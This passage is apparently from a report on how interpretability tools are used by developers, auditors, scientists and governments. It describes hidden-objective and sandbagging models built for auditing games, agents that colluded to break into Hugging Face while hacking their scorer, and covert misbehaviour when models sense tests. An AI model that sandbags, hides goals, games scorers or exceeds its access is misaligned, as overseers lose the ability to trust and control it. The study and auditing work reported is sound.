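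OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature is a weaker case. Other researchers had found, by observing models' behaviour, that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make a model behave badly in general. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect and used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature stood out, which they associated with a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature produced bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced that behaviour.

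This helped to explain what had gone wrong, and the feature might warn developers if another training run is going wrong in the same way. But the researchers could also undo the damage by training the model on a few hundred good examples. Anyone who had noticed the bad behaviour could have tried this sensible repair without an SAE, so the feature did little to guide training beyond justifying the repair afterwards.

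### Training with sparse features in 2026

Published examples from the training of leading models are still rare. The clearest from 2026 is the investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, in which NLA descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. Alibaba's Qwen team has gone further in building interpretability into training. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for seven Qwen models and experiments that use the SAEs' features to improve models. These experiments started from existing Qwen models, so they show what a developer can do with the features, but not how Alibaba trained a model it sells.

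One experiment dealt with models that suddenly switch language in the middle of an answer. The researchers found that a feature for Chinese became gradually more active in the tokens before a switch to Chinese, and that subtracting its direction made switches less common. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda L_{\text{reduce}}$$

The penalty $L_{\text{reduce}}$ grows when the Chinese feature is more active than normal on text in other languages, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The method depends on the finding, since there would be nothing to penalise without the feature.

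The results depended on the model and language. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using the SAE reduced the share of answers containing unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the better of two rival methods. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, but both rival methods reached 0.70%, so the SAE added very little. It helped much more with unwanted Korean in the same model, reducing the rate from 0.43% to 0.07%, compared with 0.22% for the better rival method. Scores on some general benchmarks fell by two or three points, while one coding score rose.

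Another experiment used SAE features to choose what kind of safety training data to write. The researchers looked for safety-related features that the existing examples rarely activated and generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 generated ones handled 77.75% of safety tests correctly. With 4,000 synthetic examples written without this guidance, the figure was 72%. Training on 120,000 real examples gave 78.75%, one percentage point more than the guided mix, with fifteen times as much safety data. Casper asked for this kind of comparison in his parable about the image classifier, and the interpretability tool did well.

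The team also tried to use steering in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several answers to a question and learns from their scores. They first steered the model towards better answers, but this did not work because steering could not make the model reason correctly and sometimes made its text less fluent. They had more success steering it towards bad answers. Models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but so rarely that they have little chance to learn not to. The researchers therefore strengthened features linked to repetition while the model generated one of its answers to each question, so that it regularly repeated itself and received a low score for doing so.

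Repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models the researchers tested. They had considered penalising the repetition features directly, as they had done with the language features, but those features were also active when a model repeated something for a good reason, such as quoting the user's question. Knowing this probably kept them from adopting a harmful fix. They did not report a comparison with a cruder way of producing bad answers, such as pasting the same sentence into an answer repeatedly. A developer would want to try that before training an SAE.

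## Red teamers and outside evaluators

Professional testers ought to be good judges of whether interpretability is useful. Red teamers attack a model to make it misbehave, and outside evaluators assess it without working for its developer. Both need to find real problems and have little reason to care whether they do so with a probe or a clever prompt. But testers who never use white-box methods may lack either interest in them or access to the model's internals. Exercises that gave testers full access are the best evidence of which reason applies.

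### Looking for planted behaviours

In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic gave a model the objective of hacking its rewards and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). This is apparently the auditing game that Amodei cited in favour of interpretability tools and that Nanda and colleagues criticised as unrealistic. The 2025 study also introduced a black-box method, user persona sampling, which gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own answer. When writing as the user, the model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

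Four teams are too few to show which tools make the difference, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, therefore gave the job to an AI agent:

1. They trained copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.
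2. They taught each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with invented documents describing the behaviour.
3. They trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

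| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper is another model that writes many different prompts for the method and returns all the results.

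The five white-box tools were honesty steering, another kind of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

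Over all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. But honesty steering did 13 points worse than chat alone, because steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. So the other four white-box tools must have added about three points on average. The three best black-box tools added between 16 and 23 points.

SAEs did best on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, whose features suggested asking about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion when it had the helper. Another model wrote code to fit specific test cases, and the SAE found features in it for the format of programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions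 about puzzles and code.

The white-box tools clearly performed worse in this comparison. The result is credible because Marks, one of the researchers, has worked on interpretability tools himself. If anything, the choice of models may have favoured white-box tools, because this kind of narrow training tends to leave readable traces in the activations.

But the helper seems to have mattered more than the black-box methods, which achieved nothing without it. It could write new prompts for each model and take hints from the agent, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracles used 50 general prompts. A model that flatters only Anthropic researchers may not compute anything unusual on a general prompt, and none of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test NLAs, which did better than other interpretability tools in Anthropic's auditing exercise.

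### A correct probe that the testers did not trust

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a similar game with human investigators. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, so that a test underestimates the danger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

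In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger that the researchers called Cedar and flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Coin tosses would produce a score this low about one time in five, so the score means little, and the reasons for the mistakes are more informative.

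The blue team told the models to play an honest or a dishonest character and trained its probes on the recorded activations. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, but the probes correctly gave it high deception scores on many of the tests. Cedar's deception scores fell when the researchers supplied the password after the game.

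The blue team noticed the high scores but did not trust them enough to act. The red team had trained two of the models to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probes. One harmless model looked deceptive only because the blue team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team had tested its probes beforehand but could not be sure that they detected deception. It had no time to use SAEs during the game. The researchers tried them afterwards and found some suspicious features, but it was unclear whether these would have led to the right verdicts.

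In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned each model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored Cedar's full performance and convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The same method would probably have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team did not have time to set it up for tests that used tools. The training also improved some harmless models, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless found it the most effective way to detect sandbagging, and they recommend that developers use it to remove any sandbagging before measuring what a model can do.

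Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a tester can do it without understanding them. An evaluator with no interest in interpretability could therefore have good reason to want more than prompt access.

Professional evaluators used white-box methods in the game. This is less clearly a case of outside use, because Joseph Bloom, one of the project's two contacts at UK AISI, co-wrote TransformerLens. Government evaluators have acquired some of the field's methods by hiring its researchers.

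### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

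Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The report describes no white-box work. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search and classify most of it.

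Henry is also right that the investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Greenblatt had earlier doubted that interpretability researchers allocated their effort well, but nobody could have read the model's activations without being able to run it, whatever they thought of interpretability.

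The restriction also ruled out useful black-box experiments, such as the edited restarts that Anthropic had relied on when it investigated its own incidents.

White-box methods might have added little even with access. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, two questions that experiments on the model could have helped to answer. Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, too long to run an NLA on every token. The agents' written reasoning was already very frank. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

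Henry considers such text weak evidence because the agents were trying to tamper with their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, all of them small tests. But it searched for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none, so its main evidence about the agents' motives was probably intact.

METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a bigger weakness, because about 5% of the agents ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. Probes on Sol's activations might have provided a partial check, but METR used the model through an API, which normally returns only text.

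### Access, interest and trust

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring for its first Frontier Risk Report. No outside evaluator had had such access before, but access to a model can mean only the ability to send it prompts.

UK AISI also relies on behaviour in its alignment tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. To see whether models could recognise such tests, UK AISI showed them records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. After the institute improved its simulation, the models could no longer reliably tell simulated ordinary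 tasks from real use, but they could still recognise the alignment tests.

Anthropic had used steering to study much the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's method works on a closed model, but it measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model with that ability might not recognise the test unprompted, or might recognise it and behave no differently.

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wants outside evaluators to be able to investigate this too. It says it has worked with all the leading developers on tests before release. In Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the auditing organisation AVERI, it asks developers for the following:

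- **More of the model.** Evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, the activations, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.
- **Steering.** If a company suppresses a model's awareness of tests in its own evaluations, it should let outside evaluators do the same. They would not need a copy of the weights, because they could work in a secure environment.
- **Equal treatment.** Outside evaluators should get the same access as the company's own, unless the company can show that they do not need it.

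This is good evidence that a lack of access holds some evaluators back. They have seen what developers can do with white-box methods and want to do it themselves. Apollo would also benefit, since deeper access would make its services more valuable.

The paper is weaker evidence that evaluators already know how to use activations. Its examples of reading or steering them come from Anthropic, including a finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of tests in 6.5% of cases and mentioned it in only 0.8%. In its own work with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of a model called o3, which an ordinary customer could not have done but which did not require access to activations. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

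More access would not solve the blue team's problem with its probes. Apollo Research argues that training can suppress warning signs less easily in a model's activations than in its answers. This may be true, and the probes did detect Cedar when its transcripts looked innocent. But Taylor and colleagues also showed that training can produce many false alarms in the activations. An evaluator who accuses a developer of releasing a deceptive model needs evidence that others will accept, and a raised probe score did not convince even the people who had trained the probe.

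OpenAI plans to let Goodfire and three other organisations assess its models from within, which could show what specialists can achieve with better access. Commercial red teams will often have less access. If a company hires one to attack a chatbot that runs on another firm's closed model, neither the red team nor the company can read the model's activations. People who modify open-weight models can read them, and they have used the field's findings about how models represent refusal.

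## Scientists in other disciplines

Access to activations is less of a problem in the sciences, because researchers often use open-weight models or train their own. These models learn from protein sequences, DNA or other scientific data. A protein model, for example, learns to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in millions of known sequences. To do this well, it may need to learn patterns that no biologist has described. Interpretability methods might extract these patterns, and a biologist could use them without caring how the model works.

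A readable feature leads to a discovery only if the pattern it represents is new and an experiment or fresh data confirms it. Interpretability researchers co-authored many of the best-known cases, so the best sign of outside use is a later paper from a group that includes none of them.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be predicted from its activations. This was a rediscovery. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have:

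1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, $z^+$, with those along worse ones, $z^-$. They looked for a direction $v$, with as few active components as possible, that satisfied $v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^-$ at every step $t$.
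3. They kept only directions that they could teach. For each one, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions exemplifying the direction, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.
4. They then dropped directions that could be rebuilt just as well from activations in human games as from activations in AlphaZero's own games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

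Fewer than 2% of the directions passed both filters. The researchers turned some of those directions into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
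| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn would advance to attack it, then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, so a queen sacrifice worked several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles on it and two of the next four.

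The scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so chance is harder to rule out than they suggest.

A more serious problem is that no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen at random. The researchers did include this comparison when they taught early versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that exemplified a concept than from random ones. Without it, it is unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just started looking for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, but think that such experienced players are less susceptible to it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,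 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved gaining space on the board while behind in material.

Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero. The grandmasters were outsiders who learned something from the research, but the study does not show whether they used it in their games.

Players also learn from programs without interpretability. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional and players had begun to train with similar programs. The rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot fully explain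 it. Still, concept vectors should be compared with ordinary practice with a strong program, and nobody has shown that they teach people the program's ideas better.

Explaining chess moves does not necessarily require activations either. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models propose chess ideas as short programs, such as a test for whether a player is ahead in material. They kept ideas that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then used them to explain why one move was better than another. Fifteen titled players preferred these explanations to those the same models wrote unaided in 60% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error (49 to 71%) leaves the preference uncertain. The explanations cover what makes a move good, which is probably all that most chess players want, and Press and Golubev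 do not claim that they describe the engine's reasoning.

### Features in protein models

Biology has produced more cases than chess, partly because its databases make features easier to check. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) of Stanford University trained SAEs on a small version of the protein model ESM-2. This version has six layers of 320 neurons each, and the SAEs split each layer into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that records what the parts of many proteins do.

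In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known biological concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, such as binding sites, compared with 15 for the neurons. But there were 32 times as many features as neurons, which accounts for most of the difference. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons.

Simon and Zou also scored features leniently by counting a whole protein region as found when a feature responded to only part of it, because a partial response can still usefully identify the region. One feature responded to just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and ordinary scoring would have counted 99% of the region as missed.

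A feature that matches a database label only rediscovers something already recorded, so Simon and Zou also looked at apparent mistakes, where a feature was active but Swiss-Prot had no matching label. One feature that normally marked a short pattern called a Nudix box was also active in a protein without that label. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein had a Nudix box, so the label was missing from Swiss-Prot but the fact was not new to biology. Another feature's activity suggested binding sites that had no label at all, which Simon and Zou say would need further validation.

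Most features matched no label. They could represent unknown biology, real but uninteresting patterns, or noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions for 1,200 features, and these descriptions predicted fairly well which other proteins would activate each feature, with a median correlation of 0.72. This makes pure noise less likely, but a description of when a feature is active may not be useful to a biologist.

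Later projects include *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which uses such features to try to find short functional patterns in proteins. The main database of these patterns had only about 350 in 2025. Identifying them experimentally is slow, so a method that suggested good candidates would save biologists a lot of work.

### Biologists who have reused the method

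In 2026, several research groups used SAEs on protein models for their own purposes, apparently without help from the people who developed the method. The clearest example is *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026), by Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga of Saitama University, the company Epsilon Molecular Engineering and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. They wanted to know what makes nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, stable when heated. They fine-tuned ESM-2 on 522 nanobodies with known melting temperatures, then trained an SAE of Simon and Zou's design on its activations.

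Some of the features linked to high melting temperatures picked out structures already known to stabilise nanobodies, while others picked out amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising. Murakami and colleagues checked selected candidates with physical simulations of amino acid substitutions, and the results supported those candidates. This is a better check than running the same model again because it is based on physics. But the simulations used predicted protein structures, and it would take laboratory experiments to show that the changes make nanobodies more stable.

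Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), bioengineers at Qilu University of Technology in China, reused a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that the developers of ESMC-6B, a protein model, had released with it. GPT-5 had already written a description of each of the SAE's 16,384 features. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, they trained a simple classifier on these features to predict which of 161 classes of reaction an enzyme catalyses.

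| Method | Correct first guess |
|---|---|
| Short stretches of the sequence | 57.3% |
| SAE features, active or not | 78.9% |
| BLASTp, which copies the answer from the most similar known protein | 80.5% |
| SAE features with their strengths | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 12.6% of the enzymes, whereas the classifier using SAE features made a prediction for every enzyme. In a harder test, the classifier sorted enzymes from a class absent from its training data into seven broad groups. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% when using short stretches of sequence.

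These results are useful, but the main comparison omits a classifier trained on the model's ordinary activations. A biologist would otherwise use this simpler method, and it might well do as well or better. The SAE's main advantage is that each prediction comes with features a person can read. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 poorly understood groups of proteins that may include enzymes, but they found these by searching existing annotations for keywords, not by using the SAE.

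*G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* (Weng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE as one part of a system for predicting which human proteins bind to an unusual folded form of RNA. The team, at Southeast University in Nanjing, trained the SAE on ESM-2, found features that mark regions known to bind RNA, and used these features to direct the system's attention. The SAE detects something biologists already understand, much as a probe would.

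All three groups used the method or a released SAE in their own research. By contrast, *From conservation scores to language models*, an October 2026 review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, mentions SAE results on ESM-2 as background. None of the three groups needed a developer's permission or needed a researcher to explain the features. However, none has confirmed a new fact about proteins in a laboratory, and two of the three mainly wanted better predictions.

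### An independent test of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA. Its developers reported finding an SAE feature for prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Microbiologists want to locate prophages partly because they can spread antibiotic resistance.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature independently. LeAnn Lindsey and her colleagues, who worked at the US National Library of Medicine, the University of Utah and elsewhere, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Their score was 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing:

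| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a specialised detection tool | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| The SAE feature | 0.636 |

The feature worked well in some genomes, but in others it was active in the wrong places or weakly active almost everywhere. It still performed nearly as well as the classifier, even though only the classifier was trained on labelled examples. This is good evidence that the feature is real. But the SAE rediscovered a known concept, and a microbiologist looking for prophages would do better with geNomad. SAEs may be better suited to finding unknown concepts than to detecting known ones.

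Other researchers have used the same approach for a practical problem in genetics. Software that looks for large changes in a person's DNA reports many that are not there. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes SAEs trained on Evo 2 to help separate real changes from false ones. The researchers used activations from layer 26 because Goodfire had analysed the same layer.

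### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The case closest to a new scientific finding is also one of the least independent. Goodfire's customer Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used the model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but wanted to know which signals the model relied on in order to test them.

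Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that linear probes found information in the model's activations about the length of each DNA fragment and about methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Earlier research on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation. The probes could not show which signal mattered for the diagnosis, so the researchers trained an SAE and traced the diagnosis back to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

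The researchers then tried to do without the model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, then put the 11 most consistently useful of these 2,478 measurements into a simple statistical model. They trained it on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another group. They did the same with measurements of methylation and of the cell types the DNA came from. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

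| Measurements | AUROC in the second group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but with only 25 people the intervals are very wide and overlap heavily. The true value for fragment length could be close to chance, and methylation could be nearly as good.

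Goodfire's claim on its *Life Sciences* page that this is the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model is premature. The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's seems to have been new, and the second group counts as fresh data. But researchers were already using fragment length to detect cancer, and someone who knew that work could have tried it on Alzheimer's without an SAE. The researchers used interpretability to choose which of many possible signals to try first. This is useful when each trial uses scarce blood samples, and Goodfire itself describes the contribution as a way of choosing between hypotheses.

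Prima Mente earns its money from such tests and Goodfire sells the tools, so both companies benefit if the result holds up. Prima Mente is still an outside user, because it went to Goodfire with a question about its own model. Goodfire says that Prima Mente needed to narrow down the possible signals before it could validate any of them and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Goodfire also says that validation in larger groups is under way.

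Social scientists and doctors could use a similar approach on text. A hospital might train an SAE on patients' notes, look for features that predict who returns within a month, and read the notes that activate them to form a hypothesis. The research that uses SAE features to predict surprises in companies' earnings is close to this. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (May 2026) explains to medical readers how SAEs work. This suggests some interest among doctors, but the paper is an introduction and doesn't report a discovery.

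### Nature, the dataset or the tool

A feature in a scientific model may have little to do with nature. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* asks whether biological foundation models contain biological structure or are "opaque statistical summaries that happen to correlate with biological outcomes". An SAE could also produce an apparent pattern from the raw data, even if the model had learned nothing.

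A good control is to run the same analysis on a model that cannot have learned anything. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, so the original matches depended on what the model had learned. But hundreds of the new features still matched individual amino acids, so finding a feature for an amino acid such as glycine does not show that the model learned anything.

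*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, uses an untrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a control. By the paper's labelling rule, 13.7% of the trained SAE's features matched known annotations, compared with 1.1% of the untrained one's. When the researchers replaced the model's internal values with the trained SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's score for predicting what proteins do fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774. The features therefore seem to preserve most of what the model uses.

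Simple classifiers can do surprisingly well on activations from a model with random weights. In the *LAMBDA* tests, LeAnn Lindsey and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA. The classifiers scored 0.951 on activations from the trained Nucleotide Transformer and 0.583, still far above guessing, on activations from the same model with random weights. Someone who saw only the second score, without knowing the weights were random, might have concluded that the model had learned a good deal about viruses.

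Researchers can also mislead themselves by how they choose features to study. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off SAE features one at a time in models of gene activity and recorded which later features changed. When he started from features that already had biological labels, 51 to 68% of the resulting links joined features with related biological roles. When he started from 20 features picked at random, the figure was 22 to 26%. That was still at least two and a half times what he got after shuffling the links, so the models did contain some biological organisation, but reporting only the labelled features would have made it look much stronger.

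These controls deal with the tool and the choice of features, but they don't help if the model has accurately learned something false from its data. Suppose a clinic processes healthy volunteers' blood immediately but leaves patients' blood standing for a day, during which the DNA breaks into shorter pieces. Fragment length would then predict the diagnosis very well, even for people the model had never seen, as long as their blood came from the same clinic.

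The second group in the Alzheimer's study matters despite its size, because samples from elsewhere are a better test. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could still reflect how the data was collected. The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it did no better than guessing. They take this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were handled would probably be absent from the Parkinson's samples, so this check cannot rule out that the classifier relies on such a quirk.

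*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) used SAE features to design new versions of proteins, then mostly relied on other trained models to judge whether the designs would work. For one protein, earlier experiments had already measured every combination of the relevant changes, so the researchers could check their designs against real measurements. Steering with the SAE produced the best versions of any method they compared. Few proteins have been measured this completely. The researchers say that laboratory tests are still necessary, partly because a change that improves a protein's function can also make it unstable.

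## Governments, regulators and standards bodies

Governments have so far mostly funded interpretability research and mentioned it in official texts. They can also require companies to use interpretability, or rely on one of its results in a decision. Governments find it harder to change course than biologists do, because they act through budgets, laws and decisions that companies can contest. A biologist can try an SAE on their own model and drop it if it does not help.

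### Public funding

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". As Breaking Defense reported, the plan treats this as an obstacle to using advanced AI where lives are at stake. It calls for a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The plan mostly sets tasks for government agencies, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

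AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. DARPA's guide for university teams, *AI Forge* (2026), draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems that industry neglects because solving them would not pay off soon.

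Five of these problems come under interpretability, but the guide uses the word broadly. One is to find out which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, which is clearly mechanistic. Another is to explain failures that build up over many steps "without access to model internals", which rules out mechanistic methods. The other three concern automated explanations, AI agents and ways to check the science that AI produces, and researchers could tackle them with or without white-box methods. The guide puts activation steering and representation engineering, which are white-box methods, under AI control. A total of public funding for "interpretability" would therefore include some black-box work and leave out some white-box work.

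Governments that fund interpretability research do not necessarily use it. AI Forge is looking for university researchers, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for universities to take part, appeared on LessWrong, one of the field's own forums. DARPA intends the research for military operators who need to predict and audit what a system will do. But it says interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and warns that automating them could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which fairly describes the risk with NLAs. NSF expected the programme's forum to start in the summer of 2026, so it has had little time to produce anything an operator could use.

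UK AISI, a government institute, funds and conducts interpretability research. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund of about £15 million that covers interpretability among many topics. Its investigators used probes in the sandbagging game, so it probably has more practical experience with white-box methods than most government bodies.

### Official verdicts and official vocabulary

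The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts to inform governments, describes methods that assess safety by examining a model's internals as "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques". It is slightly more positive about monitors that read internal computations, which it says can detect deception efficiently but lack robustness and reliability. The report came out in February 2026, before Anthropic published its NLA audits. Even so, the *AuditBench* comparison, in which black-box tools did better, gives little reason to revise the report's assessment.

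Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A minister could cite the report's verdict as a reason either to fund more research or to leave interpretability out of the law.

Searching official texts for the word "interpretability" can also mislead, because officials often mean something else by it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) defines *explainability* as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and *interpretability* as the meaning of a system's output, given the system's purpose. Finding a circuit in a model therefore contributes to explainability in NIST's terms. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that organisations using high-risk systems be able to "interpret a system's output", which a clear manual might make possible.

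### What the rules require

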